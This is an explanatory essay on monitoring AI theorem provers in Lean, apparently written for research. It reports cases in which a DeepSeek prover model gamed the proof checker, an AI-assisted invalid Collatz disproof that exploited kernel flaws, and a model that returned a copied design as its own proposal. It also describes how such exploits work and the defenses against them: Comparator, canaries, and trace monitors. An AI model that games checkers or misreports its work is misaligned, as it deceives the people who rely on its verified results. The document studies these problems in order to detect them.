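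Bodla and Yang print one of the rejected proofs, for a 1997 problem: show that a tower of n twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) and a tower of n − 1 twos leave the same remainder when divided by n. The model's proof looks like an ordinary induction. In the inductive step, it lists several tactics for Lean to try, ignoring any that fail, with the search tactic near the end as a fallback. If the earlier tactics had finished the goal, the fallback would have been harmless and the proof could have been valid. Bodla and Yang therefore used this pattern only as a reason to look closer, and needed the axiom audit to tell a harmless fallback from an exploit.

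Reports differ on which versions of Lean have the flaw. Participants in Jiang's discussion found that the theorem silently disappeared only in versions up to 4.12.0, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the flaw was fixed in 4.20.0. Bodla and Yang used 4.15.0, and invalid proofs still got past the server that compiled their proofs and scanned them for `sorry`. These may be different symptoms of one problem. In 4.9.0 the theorem is missing after Lean processes the file, whereas in 4.15.0 it exists and the audit lists `sorryAx`. The result may also depend on the server's version or settings, because a forum participant had earlier reported that the same server software flagged one of DeepSeek's proofs as incomplete.

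Zhu found that in Lean 4.19.0 the audit command could report no axioms for a theorem that used `sorry`, although Lean printed an error when it processed the theorem. An evaluator who relied on the audit alone would have missed the `sorry`.

### The attempts that failed

The most direct evidence for trace monitoring comes from benchmarks where the exploit did not work. Bodla and Yang also tested the 7B model on miniF2F and on two sets of physics problems, PhysLeandata and LeanPhysBench. On all three, the model occasionally used the exploit pattern in its attempts, but none of these attempts became an accepted proof that depended on `sorryAx`. On PhysLeandata, the pattern appeared in attempts at just 1 of the 200 problems, and none of those attempts compiled.

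An audit of the accepted proofs on these three benchmarks would have found nothing wrong, because the only signs of the habit were in attempts that most developers would have discarded.

Bodla and Yang suggest that the model did not know the physics material well enough to write the surrounding Lean code the exploit needs. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and it doesn't explain the result on miniF2F, where the model solved about three-quarters of the problems. On those easier problems, the tactics tried before the fallback may have closed the goal more often.

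This evidence is limited. The pattern appeared for only one problem on PhysLeandata, and Bodla and Yang give no counts for the other two benchmarks. They were looking for an exploit that others had already described, and they write that they are not Lean experts and that their screening could miss undocumented exploits. Some of the attempts with the pattern may have been clumsy but legitimate, since the search tactic is a normal tool for Lean users.

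In this case, the accepted proofs on PutnamBench had already revealed the model's habit of exploiting a flaw in Lean. But a developer who had tested it only on physics would have needed the failed attempts to notice the habit. The same would be true after a fix to Lean. The model would keep trying the exploit until further training removed the habit, but those attempts would fail and every accepted proof would pass the audit. A record of the failed attempts could then warn the developer that the model might use a similar flaw if it found one.

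Auditors who work from published proofs can't look for such attempts. *ProofGate*, for example, presents a tool for auditing provers and applies it to 635 published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B.

### Exploits that nobody has documented

A trace monitor would have to recognise a new exploit among discarded attempts without a known pattern to search for. GasStationManager tried an informal version of this in May 2025 with two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, neither of which had access to Lean. When given DeepSeek's invalid miniF2F proof, both models flagged the line with the search tactic as a gap.

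The two models were less reliable in other ways. Zhu found that o3 also reported errors that did not exist, while Claude overlooked real ones. When GasStationManager gave them a DeepSeek proof that had passed the checkers, both wrongly called it invalid because they could not follow some of its tactics. They did better on a few other proofs. The test was far too small to give an error rate, and more recent models might do better. But a monitor that flagged every proof it couldn't follow would be hard to use on a search with thousands of attempts.

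GasStationManager also proposed adding canaries (statements the developers know to be false) to the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of a canary, the checker must have a flaw, and nobody has to decide whether the proof looks suspicious. Developers could also include both a statement and its negation and see whether the model "proves" both.

Rute pointed out that a language model may not try to prove an obviously false statement, so canaries would have to be subtle. GasStationManager warned that if developers discard every model that a canary catches, the models they keep may be the ones that have learned to avoid canaries. Saved attempts could make canaries more informative, because a burst of exploit-like attempts on a false theorem would be worth investigating even if they all failed.

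### The Collatz "disproof"

Unlike the DeepSeek exploit, an invalid AI-assisted proof got past Lean's kernel in July 2026. It concerned the Collatz conjecture, which is that repeating a certain procedure on any positive whole number eventually produces 1. Each step halves the number if it is even, or multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have been unable to settle the conjecture for nearly a century. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that it is false. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that both Lean and an independent checker called nanoda accepted the proof.

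The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because the kernel failed to check one part of certain data-type definitions. With this flaw, it could accept a proof of any statement. The part of Lean that reads the file would normally catch the faulty definition, but the disproof included a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the flaw. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour and released it in version 4.32.2.

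Nanoda had a different flaw, which its developers had fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report. The disproof exploited both flaws, because the older version of nanoda would accept the expression that Lean's kernel failed to inspect.

It is unclear whether Kumar or the AI model went looking for these flaws. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release notes, credits Kumar with discovering the kernel flaw and showing that one proof could exploit both checkers, but does not mention AI. In a later account, partly reproduced in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers write that Kumar produced the disproof "with AI assistance". According to that account, Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the nanoda flaw had been reported so recently, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix,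 suggests that the timing reflects the arrival of models strong enough to find such flaws.

Breitner's suggestion has some support. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records that Lean's developers had fixed another kernel flaw on 22 July, which Patrick Hulin had discovered with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that summer, Trail of Bits' researchers found the bug behind their bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. That bug was outside the kernel and affects stable versions up to 4.33.1, but it is fixed in 4.34.0-rc1. These cases show that current models can help people find flaws in Lean, but not that a prover would look for one when its task is to prove a theorem.

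How worrying the Collatz case is depends on what Kumar asked the model to do. If he asked it to find a flaw and chose a famous conjecture to demonstrate it, this was ordinary security research. If he asked it to settle the conjecture and it exploited the kernel instead, the case is much more worrying than DeepSeek's, because the model would have combined flaws in two separate checkers without being asked. Kumar and the model may also have found the first flaw by accident and then pursued it together.

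A complete search trace could have gone a long way towards settling the matter:

- Kumar's instructions would show whether he asked for a flaw, a disproof or something else.
- The order of the attempts would show whether the model worked on the mathematics before it turned to the kernel, and whether it tested the flaw on a simpler statement first.
- Any versions that nanoda rejected would show how the disproof came to fit both checkers, and whether Kumar or the model suggested the changes.
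- A log of the files and web pages that the model opened would show whether it read the nanoda report while it worked.

The last of these would not be enough on its own, because the model could also have learned about the nanoda flaw in training. Ruling that out would require knowing that the model's training data ended before the report appeared.

### Signs of exploitation

These cases, and what provers could record, suggest several signs a trace monitor might look for. The table shows which ones people have observed in an AI prover.

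| Sign | Observed? | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An odd construction keeps recurring | Yes, in the 7B model's accepted proofs and failed attempts | A useful technique or a harmless fallback |
| The number of solved problems jumps, or a weaker model beats a stronger one | Yes, in the 7B model's PutnamBench scores | A real improvement |
| Lean prints unusual messages alongside a pass | Yes, for DeepSeek's invalid miniF2F proof | A clumsy but valid proof |
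| Similar checker errors come in clusters | No published example | A recurring mistake in the model's Lean code |
| A goal closes although the prover's value estimate was poor | No published example as a sign of exploitation | A mistaken estimate |
| The checker accepts a canary | No published example | The developers wrongly labelled the theorem as false |

Published scores already showed the jump in solved problems, but a trace could have connected it to its cause. If most proofs of the newly solved problems shared an unusual construction, a monitor could have flagged them for an axiom audit before anyone announced the result.

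The unusual messages would have been easy to miss. When a participant in Jiang's discussion compiled the invalid miniF2F proof in a version of Lean that showed the `sorry` warning, the search tactic also printed about 800 lines of suggestions, and Lean reported that several later tactics never ran. Zhu got the same warnings about unused tactics in the older version, which did not show the `sorry` warning. But Zhu also found that one of the invalid PutnamBench proofs produced no warnings or errors, so the messages were not a dependable sign.

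A prover that was deliberately testing its checker would probably produce clusters of similar errors. It might submit dozens of proofs that differ in one detail, using Lean's response to each to adjust the next. An agent that receives Lean's error messages could do this within a single session. Whole-proof samplers make independent attempts, so their failures would look more like repeated uses of one trick than a series of tests. The 7B model may never have produced such a cluster, even in training, because one proof that passed by luck could have been enough for it to start repeating the trick.

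## Would a stronger checker make search monitoring unnecessary?

The exploits of Lean's checkers described so far all relied on flaws that developers could fix. This suggests that, instead of reading search traces, developers could take the simpler approach of improving the checker until no invalid proof gets through and ignoring whatever else the prover tried. A failed exploit would then do no more harm than a failed algebra step. A checker is also more practical than a trace monitor because it gives a yes-or-no answer and anyone who has the proof can run it, whereas the search trace usually stays with the developer. Rute argued similarly in GasStationManager's discussion of how to train provers. He expected a well-designed checker to leave only a small amount of heavily inspected code to attack, so that beating it would take something as ingenious as a true kernel bug.

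### How Comparator checks a proof

Rute wanted the organisation behind Lean to own a tool that checked axioms and theorem statements as well as proofs. That organisation, a non-profit called the Lean FRO, has since built one called Comparator, originally for a series of AI mathematics competitions. It takes two files. The challenge file comes from someone trustworthy and contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The solution file comes from the prover and contains the same theorem with a real proof. According to the documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, the program then does the following:

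1. It builds each file in a sandbox, which limits what the file's code can change on the computer.
2. It exports each result as plain data that contains definitions and proofs but no code to run.
3. It confirms that the theorem, and every definition its statement uses, is the same in both exports.
4. It checks that the proof depends only on permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones.
5. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, through nanoda as well.

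The sandbox is necessary because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean processes it. Without it, a malicious solution could replace the theorem in the challenge file with an easier one. The comparison and the axiom check would have rejected DeepSeek's invalid proofs, which either lacked the theorem or depended on `sorryAx`.

The axiom check also stops the bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because the proof needs `native_decide`, whose extra axiom Comparator doesn't normally permit. Trail of Bits built the proof from a Lean function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition correctly returns an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. This let the researchers prove that the same text was both empty and not empty, and any theorem follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers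 fixed the memory error behind the bug about three hours after the report, and the remaining mismatch within five days.

A checker that permits only a short list of axioms also rejects some legitimate proofs. GasStationManager found that 11 of Kimina-Prover's miniF2F solutions used `native_decide`, at least one of them apparently just to count the elements of a small set.

Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, showed why the export step matters. He forced a negative number into a place where Lean expected a natural number, which created a malformed object in the computer's memory. The kernel evaluated this object as neither greater than 2⁶³ − 1 nor less than or equal to it. Hanson used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, and the axiom audit listed only `propext`. SafeVerify accepted the proof because it reads Lean's compiled files, which preserve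 the malformed object. Comparator's export turned the object into the ordinary number 4,294,967,296, and the proof failed. SafeVerify's developer fixed this case within hours. Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, replied that any checker that loads compiled files from an attacker will be open to similar tricks.

Even the axiom audit is only as reliable as the software that performs it. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) describes a project that uses search to design controllers and Lean to check theorems about them. Its original audit read the list of axioms from the log that Lean printed. The researchers had AI agents attack the pipeline, and the agents found that a Lean file could print a fake list into the log, which led the audit to accept a proof of False. A separate program now gets the axioms directly from Lean.

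In ordinary use, the strict tools seem to agree well. *OEIS Open* (2026) used SafeVerify to check AI-written proofs of conjectures about integer sequences, then ran Comparator as a second check. Comparator confirmed every proof that SafeVerify had accepted, except those for five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources.

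Comparator's guarantee is still valid only if the sandbox holds, nobody has compiled the solution on the same machine beforehand, and the kernel is correct. The last condition failed repeatedly in 2026.

### Several kernels

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) describes three ways to gain confidence in a kernel. Users can run a second, independent verifier on the same proof, prove the kernel correct in some further theory, or keep it small enough for people to check by hand. Lean's users have put a lot of work into independent verifiers, and a public site, the Lean Kernel Arena, runs many of them on the same tests.

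According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*, version 4.35.0 of Lean's own kernel rejects all 97 invalid test proofs and accepts all 150 valid ones. According to the Arena's *Checker "kiota"*, a kernel written from scratch in Rust rejects 95 and accepts 147, and gives no verdict on the other five, one of which is the Navier–Stokes proof. Neither kernel gives a wrong verdict, but a good score only shows that a kernel handles known tricks.

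The time needed to check a finished proof is not a serious obstacle. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* lists 34 minutes for the official kernel to check all of Mathlib and 16 minutes for nanoda.

There are fewer independent checks than kernels because some kernels reuse code from others. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a modified copy of nanoda that could have inherited nanoda's bugs. Another kernel, lean4lean, has code for data types ported from the official kernel. It therefore had the same flaw that let the false disproof through, as skybrian's extracts from the Collatz postmortem explain.

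### Eight flaws in one summer

Between July and September 2026, Lean's release notes listed eight flaws that could let Lean accept a false theorem. The July notes are in the Lean Language Reference. The 10 August notes (Lean, 2026) mark which flaws affect Comparator, and the 21 August notes (Lean, 2026) report how other kernels handled three more flaws.

| Fixed | Flaw | Affects Comparator with Lean's kernel alone? | Nanoda |
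|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Stray variables allowed in one kind of definition | No | Not reported |
| 28 July | Part of some data-type definitions unchecked (the Collatz flaw) | Yes | Lacked this flaw, but an older version had another |
| 10 August | Some types that could be propositions not recognised | Yes | Should catch it |
| 10 August | Names could clash with the kernel's internal ones | No | Not reported |
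| 10 August | An error in the module system | No | Not reported |
| 21 August | Equality checks depended on earlier checks | Probably | Caught both known exploits |
| 21 August | Data could be extracted from a proof | Probably | Accepted the bogus proof |
| 21 August | A memory counter could overflow | Probably | Not affected |

The word "probably" marks an inference. The later notes for version 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026) describe the last three flaws as a danger when checking proofs from an untrusted source, and Comparator is meant for checking such proofs.

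Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three, using the company's internal models. One involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal. The kernel might fail to show that A equals C when comparing them directly, but succeed if it had already matched A with B and B with C. A carefully built input could use this inconsistency to derive False, and an OpenAI agent built two such exploits, both of which Nanoda caught.

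Nanoda accepted the same bogus proof that exploited the data-extraction flaw in Lean's kernel, although its developer wrote it separately in another language. In Lean, any two proofs of the same proposition count as equal. Suppose one proof that "some number exists" uses 0 and another uses 1. If a user could extract the numbers, the equality of the two proofs would give 0 = 1. The kernel therefore has to reject such extractions, so it must first check whether it is dealing with a proposition. When the check was inconclusive, the kernel treated the input as not a proposition instead of rejecting it.

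Hindustan Times reported that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another, and that was true of most of these flaws. Comparator with an up-to-date nanoda would have been much harder to beat than Lean's kernel alone. But separate programmers can make the same mistake, as happened with the data-extraction flaw, and one proof can exploit a different mistake in each kernel, as the Collatz disproof did. Lean's developers believe lean4lean doesn't have the data-extraction flaw, so adding it as another checker would probably have exposed that flaw, but it would not have helped with the Collatz flaw.

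Some weaknesses lay outside the kernels' own code. Older versions of GMP, a library that Lean uses for arithmetic with large numbers, contained bugs that could make Lean accept false results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had used one of those versions.

Lean's developers fixed all eight flaws and added several defensive checks. Apart from Kumar's Collatz disproof, nobody seems to have published a false result that relied on one of the flaws before its fix. This may support the objection, but AI models have shown they can find serious flaws in a widely used checker within weeks of each other, and nobody knows how many remain.

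### A bet on the next false proof

Two specialists have bet $256 on whether such a flaw will fool experts. One works on applied security and formal methods, and the other writes and reviews code at the Mathlib Initiative. The security specialist wins if, within a year of the bet, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss the proof, and its flaw takes at least 48 hours to discover. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement.

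The security specialist argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on Lean proofs, and that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. As models improve, he expects their exploits to become too subtle for a quick expert review. He doesn't count the Collatz disproof as an example because, in his account, Kumar found the flaw and used it playfully to publicise his company, and everyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could spot the cheat.

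He also asks whether OpenAI's models found all the flaws the company reported to Lean's developers because someone asked them to, or found some while trying to earn a reward. Lean's release notes describe the work as adversarial testing, which suggests a deliberate search. If a model had found even one of the flaws while it was supposed to be proving something else, that would be the clearest known case of a prover attacking a kernel. The published fixes look the same either way, but OpenAI's records of the runs would show which happened.

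The Mathlib programmer also expects AI models to find new flaws and use them. He bets against a 48-hour delay because a Lean proof can be inspected in many ways, and an exploit that gets past the kernel usually looks wrong under at least one of the others. For instance, the faulty definition in the Collatz disproof causes an error when someone writes it as ordinary Lean code. Code that avoids Lean's normal checks also has to call a few distinctive functions, which a text search can often find. Because Comparator's export contains no code to run, investigators can load a suspicious proof into a fresh copy of Lean and test it without exposing their machines to attack.

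His case seems strongest for short proofs. He concedes that an exploit hidden in a very large body of code is "a completely different story", and AI-assisted proofs have already reached that size, as with the 17-million-line Riemann library. Automated tests can still cover millions of lines, but they only check for what their authors thought of. He also says that he gave little attention to errors in the trusted statement, which count towards the bet, so the security specialist could win even if Lean's kernels have no more bugs.

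Both arguments are about how well people can inspect a finished proof. A search trace could make that inspection faster. A prover that tested a malformed definition on a few small examples before using it would leave short failed attempts in the trace, and these might be much easier to find and understand than one bad definition among millions of lines.

### Training with a stronger checker

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that developers use versions of Lean with the known bugs fixed, check the axioms behind each proof, and base the training reward on the strictest verification available. They also want evaluators to record the exact proof that the checker accepted. Rute suggested an approach that takes less compute, with a fast checker during training and more rigorous checks at intervals and on every published result.

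Speed matters because a training run may check thousands of proofs per round. Axiom Math's *comparator*, the documentation for a hosted version of the tool, describes it as slower and more thorough than the company's usual check. The page lists Lean 4.21.0 as the only supported version, which is older than all the fixes of summer 2026. VulnCheck's security advisory, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, rates the Collatz flaw 6.8 out of 10 and lists every version before 4.32.2 as affected. A strict procedure running on an old kernel can therefore still reward a known exploit.

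Under Rute's arrangement, a prover could also earn rewards for an exploit over many rounds before a rigorous check exposed it. By then the prover might use the exploit routinely, as DeepSeek's 7B model did. Strict checking from the start would avoid this for any flaw the strict checker catches.

A checker that returns only "pass" or "fail", however strong, does not discourage a prover from trying to exploit it. A failed exploit earns a reward of 0, the same as an honest proof with a mistake, so a prover with little chance of finding an honest proof loses nothing by trying an exploit instead. GasStationManager worried that this kind of training rewards models for breaking the checker and doesn't notify anyone when they do. A record of the failed attempts could give some warning before one succeeds.

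Besides canaries, GasStationManager proposed training a second language model to judge the prover's accepted proofs by informal reasoning, without access to Lean. The judge would state how likely each proof was to be valid, and a proper scoring rule would reward it for honesty. One such rule gives the judge a score of

1 − (p − y)²

where p is the probability it states, and y is 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. If the judge believes that a proof has a 70% chance of being valid, it expects a score of 0.79 for saying so but only 0.70 for claiming to be certain.

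Finding y is difficult. If developers use the checker's verdict as y, the judge will lose points whenever it correctly flags a proof that exploits an unknown flaw in the checker. Canaries could supply some reliable values, since their y is always 0. Developers would also have to be careful about using the judge's output to train the prover. The two bettors warn that a model trained to get past both Lean's kernel and its monitors might also become good at fooling people.

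### What a better checker cannot settle

A stronger checker would make search monitoring mostly unnecessary for someone who only wants to know whether a formal theorem is true. A well-run Comparator check with several current kernels rules out missing proofs, unapproved axioms and altered statements, and makes kernel exploits much harder. Reading the search would add little, except to help find flaws in the checker sooner.

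Checking a formal theorem cannot establish that the theorem answers the intended question. In an example from Comparator's documentation, a challenge asks a prover to decide whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true by choosing a proposition P and proving that the hypothesis holds exactly when P does. The intended answer is for P to be True or False, but the prover can define P as the Riemann Hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Reservoir advises users to have such definitions checked separately, possibly by a person. The problem also occurs in practice. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a research swarm in which the checker accepted 34 of 71 Lean tasks through a shortcut in a definition.

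A correct result can also have a misleading origin. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, the language model found a winning design saved from an earlier run and returned it as its own proposal. The researchers excluded that run from their studies, but the design may have been good, and testing its correctness would not have revealed the copying. A prover with access to old files could copy a proof in the same way.

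A checker has nothing to examine when a prover holds back and submits no proof. A stronger checker would not help, because the only evidence would be in what the prover tried and how it stopped.

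## Can the search expose a misstated theorem or a suspicious lemma?

Even a strict checker accepts a correct proof of a misformalization, which is a formal statement that does not say what the intended theorem says. A proof can also be technically valid but rest on something it shouldn't. The main possibilities are:

- The statement is weaker than intended. One textbook exercise asks for a proof that any group of order 312 has a normal Sylow p-subgroup (a particular kind of subgroup) for some prime p that divides 312. The Lean version forgot to say that p is prime, so a solver can choose p = 1 and the subgroup that contains only the identity.
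- The hypotheses contradict each other, so they imply anything. Another problem assumes that a sequence strictly increases and that its last term equals its first, which is impossible for two or more terms.
- The proof relies on an unsafe axiom, or on a lemma so strong that it settles goals it should have nothing to do with.

The first two examples come from an audit of Lean benchmarks by Ammanamanchi and colleagues. People can often find such problems by reading the statement and the finished proof. The search trace is useful when it contains information missing from both.

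### An audit of five benchmarks

The audit covered miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench, which developers use to compare provers. With their forks, these came to 13 versions and 10,318 problems, many of them counted more than once.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for error-prone patterns in Lean. Lean gives a value to many expressions that are normally undefined. Dividing by 0 gives 0, the square root of a negative number is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. When a statement contains a/b, one program tries to prove from the hypotheses that b is not 0 and issues a warning only if it fails. Other programs search for counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and added axioms.

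The programs produced 4,833 findings, most of which are warnings that a person still has to assess. Only 398 came with a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong (the paper gives 399 in one place). About half of these seem to be the 199 axioms declared in ProverBench. Such an axiom may be true. For example, Ammanamanchi and colleagues print one stating that if a > −1, then −a/(1 + a) > −1. This is true because the left side equals 1/(1 + a) − 1, but a solver could cite it without proving it.

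Language models were of limited help in sorting the warnings. On 55 warnings that the researchers labelled, Gemini 3.0 Flash was right 83% of the time. But 42 of the 55 were real problems, so someone who accepted every warning would have been right 76% of the time. The researchers also asked models to compare formal statements with the original problems, across 92 problems and six types of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the known errors, but only 30% of its alarms were correct.

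Misstated problems can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified errors that made them unprovable, and ran two provers on them before and after correcting the statements. Neither prover solved any of the originals. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Weakened statements raise scores instead, and pass rates fell when the researchers used a corrected version of ProofNet. A benchmark can contain both kinds of error, so its overall score may look reasonable even if many of its problems are wrong.

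Misstatements may be more common in training data. Hubert and colleagues asked Lean experts to judge how AlphaProof's language model translated 50 Olympiad problems. The experts accepted 60% of the translations overall, but only a third of those in combinatorics. The model translated each training problem several times to improve the odds that at least one version was right, so a large share of AlphaProof's 80 million training statements probably don't match the original problems.

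### When the statement is too weak

An easy proof is often the first sign that a theorem has been stated too weakly. Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved a version of Erdős problem 124 that was weaker than Erdős intended. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody noticed the mistake until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

Tsoukalas and colleagues had similar experiences with AlphaProof Nexus. Erdős problems 125 and 741(i) ask about the "density" of a set of whole numbers. The formal statements used natural density, which is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to the set. This limit does not always exist. After Nexus found proofs for these versions, the wording changed to "lower density" for problem 125 and "upper density" for problem 741(i). These are the lowest and highest values that the share keeps coming back to, and they always exist. Nexus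 then solved the corrected problems too.

Another case is Problem 57 on the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems, which asks whether two spaces of functions are the same. Nexus solved it for real-valued functions, but Green told the researchers he had meant complex-valued ones. Nexus couldn't immediately solve that version, but a numerical search suggested a counterexample. The researchers stated in Lean that the counterexample works, and Nexus proved it.

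A trace probably could not have revealed what Green meant, but it could show whether the prover noticed a mismatch. An agent that reasons in English might write that the formal problem is much easier than the famous one, and then prove the formal version anyway. The finished proof would be the same if the agent had noticed nothing, so anyone studying the agent's behavior would need the log.

Developers can also design the task so that the search tests the statement. Gemini translated 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences into Lean, and Nexus first had to prove "test lemmas" showing that each formal definition gives the right first few terms. If Nexus disproves a test lemma, the definition is wrong, and the disproof is worth keeping even though it would never appear in a published proof. But a conjecture can be badly translated even if its definition is correct.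 Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore reviewed the results by hand and counted 44 conjectures as both correctly stated and newly proved.

An unexpected step in a proof can have an innocent explanation. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle formalized. The mathematicians later found that a function in the draft could send different inputs to the same output, which the proof did not allow. This confused them because Lean had already accepted the formal proof. When they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked. A monitor that flagged every departure from the informal proof would have flagged this correct repair. Aristotle's failed attempts with the original function, if it made any, might have explained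 the change more quickly.

### Contradictory hypotheses

An early version of CombiBench contained an example of contradictory hypotheses. The problem, from the 2011 Olympiad shortlist, concerns an infinite periodic word W, made of the letters a and b, whose shortest period N is greater than 2ⁿ. A finite word is "ubiquitous" if adding either letter to either end always gives a word that appears in W. The task is to prove that there are at least n ubiquitous words.

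To say that N is the smallest period, the Lean statement assumed that no natural number below N is a period of W. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and every word has period 0 because shifting a word by zero places changes nothing. N is greater than 0, so the assumption implies that 0 is not a period. This short lemma, adapted from the example, derives the contradiction:

```
theorem no_smallest_period (W : ℤ → Fin 2) (N : ℕ) (hN : 0 < N)
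    (h : ∀ k : ℕ, k < N → ¬ Function.Periodic W k) : False :=
  h 0 hN (by simp)
```

The last line applies h to the number 0 and uses `simp` to prove that 0 is a period, contradicting h. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof of the theorem about ubiquitous words needs no argument about words. The fix is to assume only that no k with 0 < k < N is a period, and CombiBench has since corrected the problem.

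A reader can see this shortcut in the finished proof if it derives False explicitly, as in the model-written proof that Ammanamanchi and colleagues print. Lean's automation can also use a contradiction without an explicit step that derives False. In that case, someone can keep the hypotheses, replace the theorem's conclusion with False, and run a prover on the new statement. If the prover succeeds, the hypotheses are contradictory.

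Automated reasoning has long had a related test. Many older provers, including Vampire and E, work by refutation, which means they add the conjecture's negation to the axioms and search for a contradiction. Suppose the axioms are "x < 0" and "x > 0" and the conjecture is "x is prime". The prover adds "x is not prime" and soon finds a contradiction between the two axioms. A reader who traces the steps back from the contradiction won't find "x is not prime", so the axioms must be inconsistent, and the same steps would also "prove" that x is not prime.

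In a Lean theorem, the hypotheses take the place of those axioms. The test can reveal an inconsistency but can't rule one out, because a prover may use the negated conjecture even when it doesn't need to.

For most vacuous theorems, the trace adds little, because a prover that derives False from the hypotheses has finished its proof, and the contradiction is visible there. The trace can help in two cases. A whole-proof sampler may find several valid proofs, and its developers may publish one that looks like ordinary mathematics while another goes through False. An attempt may also reach the contradiction but fail for an unrelated reason, such as a syntax error or a timeout. The problem then counts as unsolved, and only the discarded attempt shows what is wrong with it.

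A monitor that flagged every derivation of False would also flag many normal proofs. The usual proof that √2 is irrational assumes that p² = 2q² for positive whole numbers p and q and derives a contradiction. A Lean statement of this result may have False as its conclusion, and then its hypotheses are supposed to be contradictory. Provers also derive False within a proof to rule out impossible cases, such as n = 0 when the theorem assumes n > 0. A contradiction is a warning sign when it follows from the theorem's hypotheses alone and the theorem is supposed to be about something that exists.

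### Proof and disproof

During training, AlphaProof receives each statement with a randomly chosen instruction to prove it or disprove it. Disproofs are useful because some misformalized statements are false. One CombiBench problem is to prove that, given any 997 points in the plane, the midpoints of all the pairs include at least 1,991 different points. The original Lean version was false because it didn't require the 997 points to be distinct. If they are all in the same place, there is only one midpoint.

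A prover that only tries to prove this statement will fail and get the same score as if the problem had been too hard. A saved disproof would show that the statement was false. This is perhaps the clearest case in which a trace can reveal a misstated theorem, since a false statement never gets an accepted proof for anyone to inspect. Hubert and colleagues already use this idea on a small scale, making quick attempts at proof and disproof as part of choosing a translation.

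A prover might also appear to prove a statement and its opposite. What this means depends on which opposite it proved. Suppose the theorem says that every x with property H also has property C.

| Opposite statement | What it means if the checker accepts proofs of both |
|---|---|
| Some x has H but not C | The axioms are inconsistent or the checker has a flaw |
| Every x with H lacks C | No x has H, so the hypotheses are contradictory |

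AlphaProof uses the opposite shown in the top row. In the example about words, it could prove the faulty theorem by deriving False from the impossible hypotheses, but it could not disprove it, because a disproof would require a word that satisfies those hypotheses. An accepted proof and disproof of the same statement would therefore be much more alarming than a vacuous theorem.

Trying to prove the opposite statement, shown in the bottom row, is a good test for vacuous theorems. If a prover shows both that W has at least n ubiquitous words and that it has fewer than n, no word W can satisfy the hypotheses. A developer could run this test on any theorem without reading the rest of the search.

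AlphaProof's training would often miss a conflict between a proof and a disproof. It doesn't retry a statement after disproving it, so a conflict would normally show up only if the proof came first. Developers who wanted to use such conflicts as a test would have to schedule attempts at both the proof and the disproof, much as GasStationManager suggested for finding flaws in the checker.

Even a recorded conflict could have a harmless cause. Two different statements might have the same label in the log, or an update to Lean's library between the two attempts might have changed a definition. AlphaProof's search software uses a private axiom that is inconsistent, so a result that had not yet been through the final check could depend on it. Rechecking both proofs in the same version of Lean, with an axiom audit, would rule out these explanations.

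One would expect an agent exploring an open problem to try both to prove and to disprove a statement, so finding both kinds of attempt is not suspicious in itself. Erdős problem 125, for example, is a yes-or-no question, and Nexus has to fill in the answer as well as the proof. An example of its prompt shows a previous attempt that answered no and a current plan that answers yes.

### Lemmas that prove too much

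An axiom audit of the finished proof is usually enough to find an unsafe axiom, including a `sorry` that the proof inherits by citing an unproved problem in a benchmark file. To prevent such citations, Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks use Lean's `proof_wanted` keyword, which states a theorem but doesn't let anyone cite it.

A suspicious lemma may have a complete proof that depends only on the standard axioms. Such a lemma is true in Lean, so if it proves goals that seem unrelated, the likely cause is a bad definition. For example, if a library used the faulty description of a smallest period in a hundred theorems, `no_smallest_period` could prove all of them, whatever their conclusions about the words.

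Lean's proof terms record which lemmas each theorem uses, so anyone with the finished library can count how often each lemma appears. A trace could also show that a prover found a lemma while working on one theorem and then tried it on every other theorem, including those where it failed.

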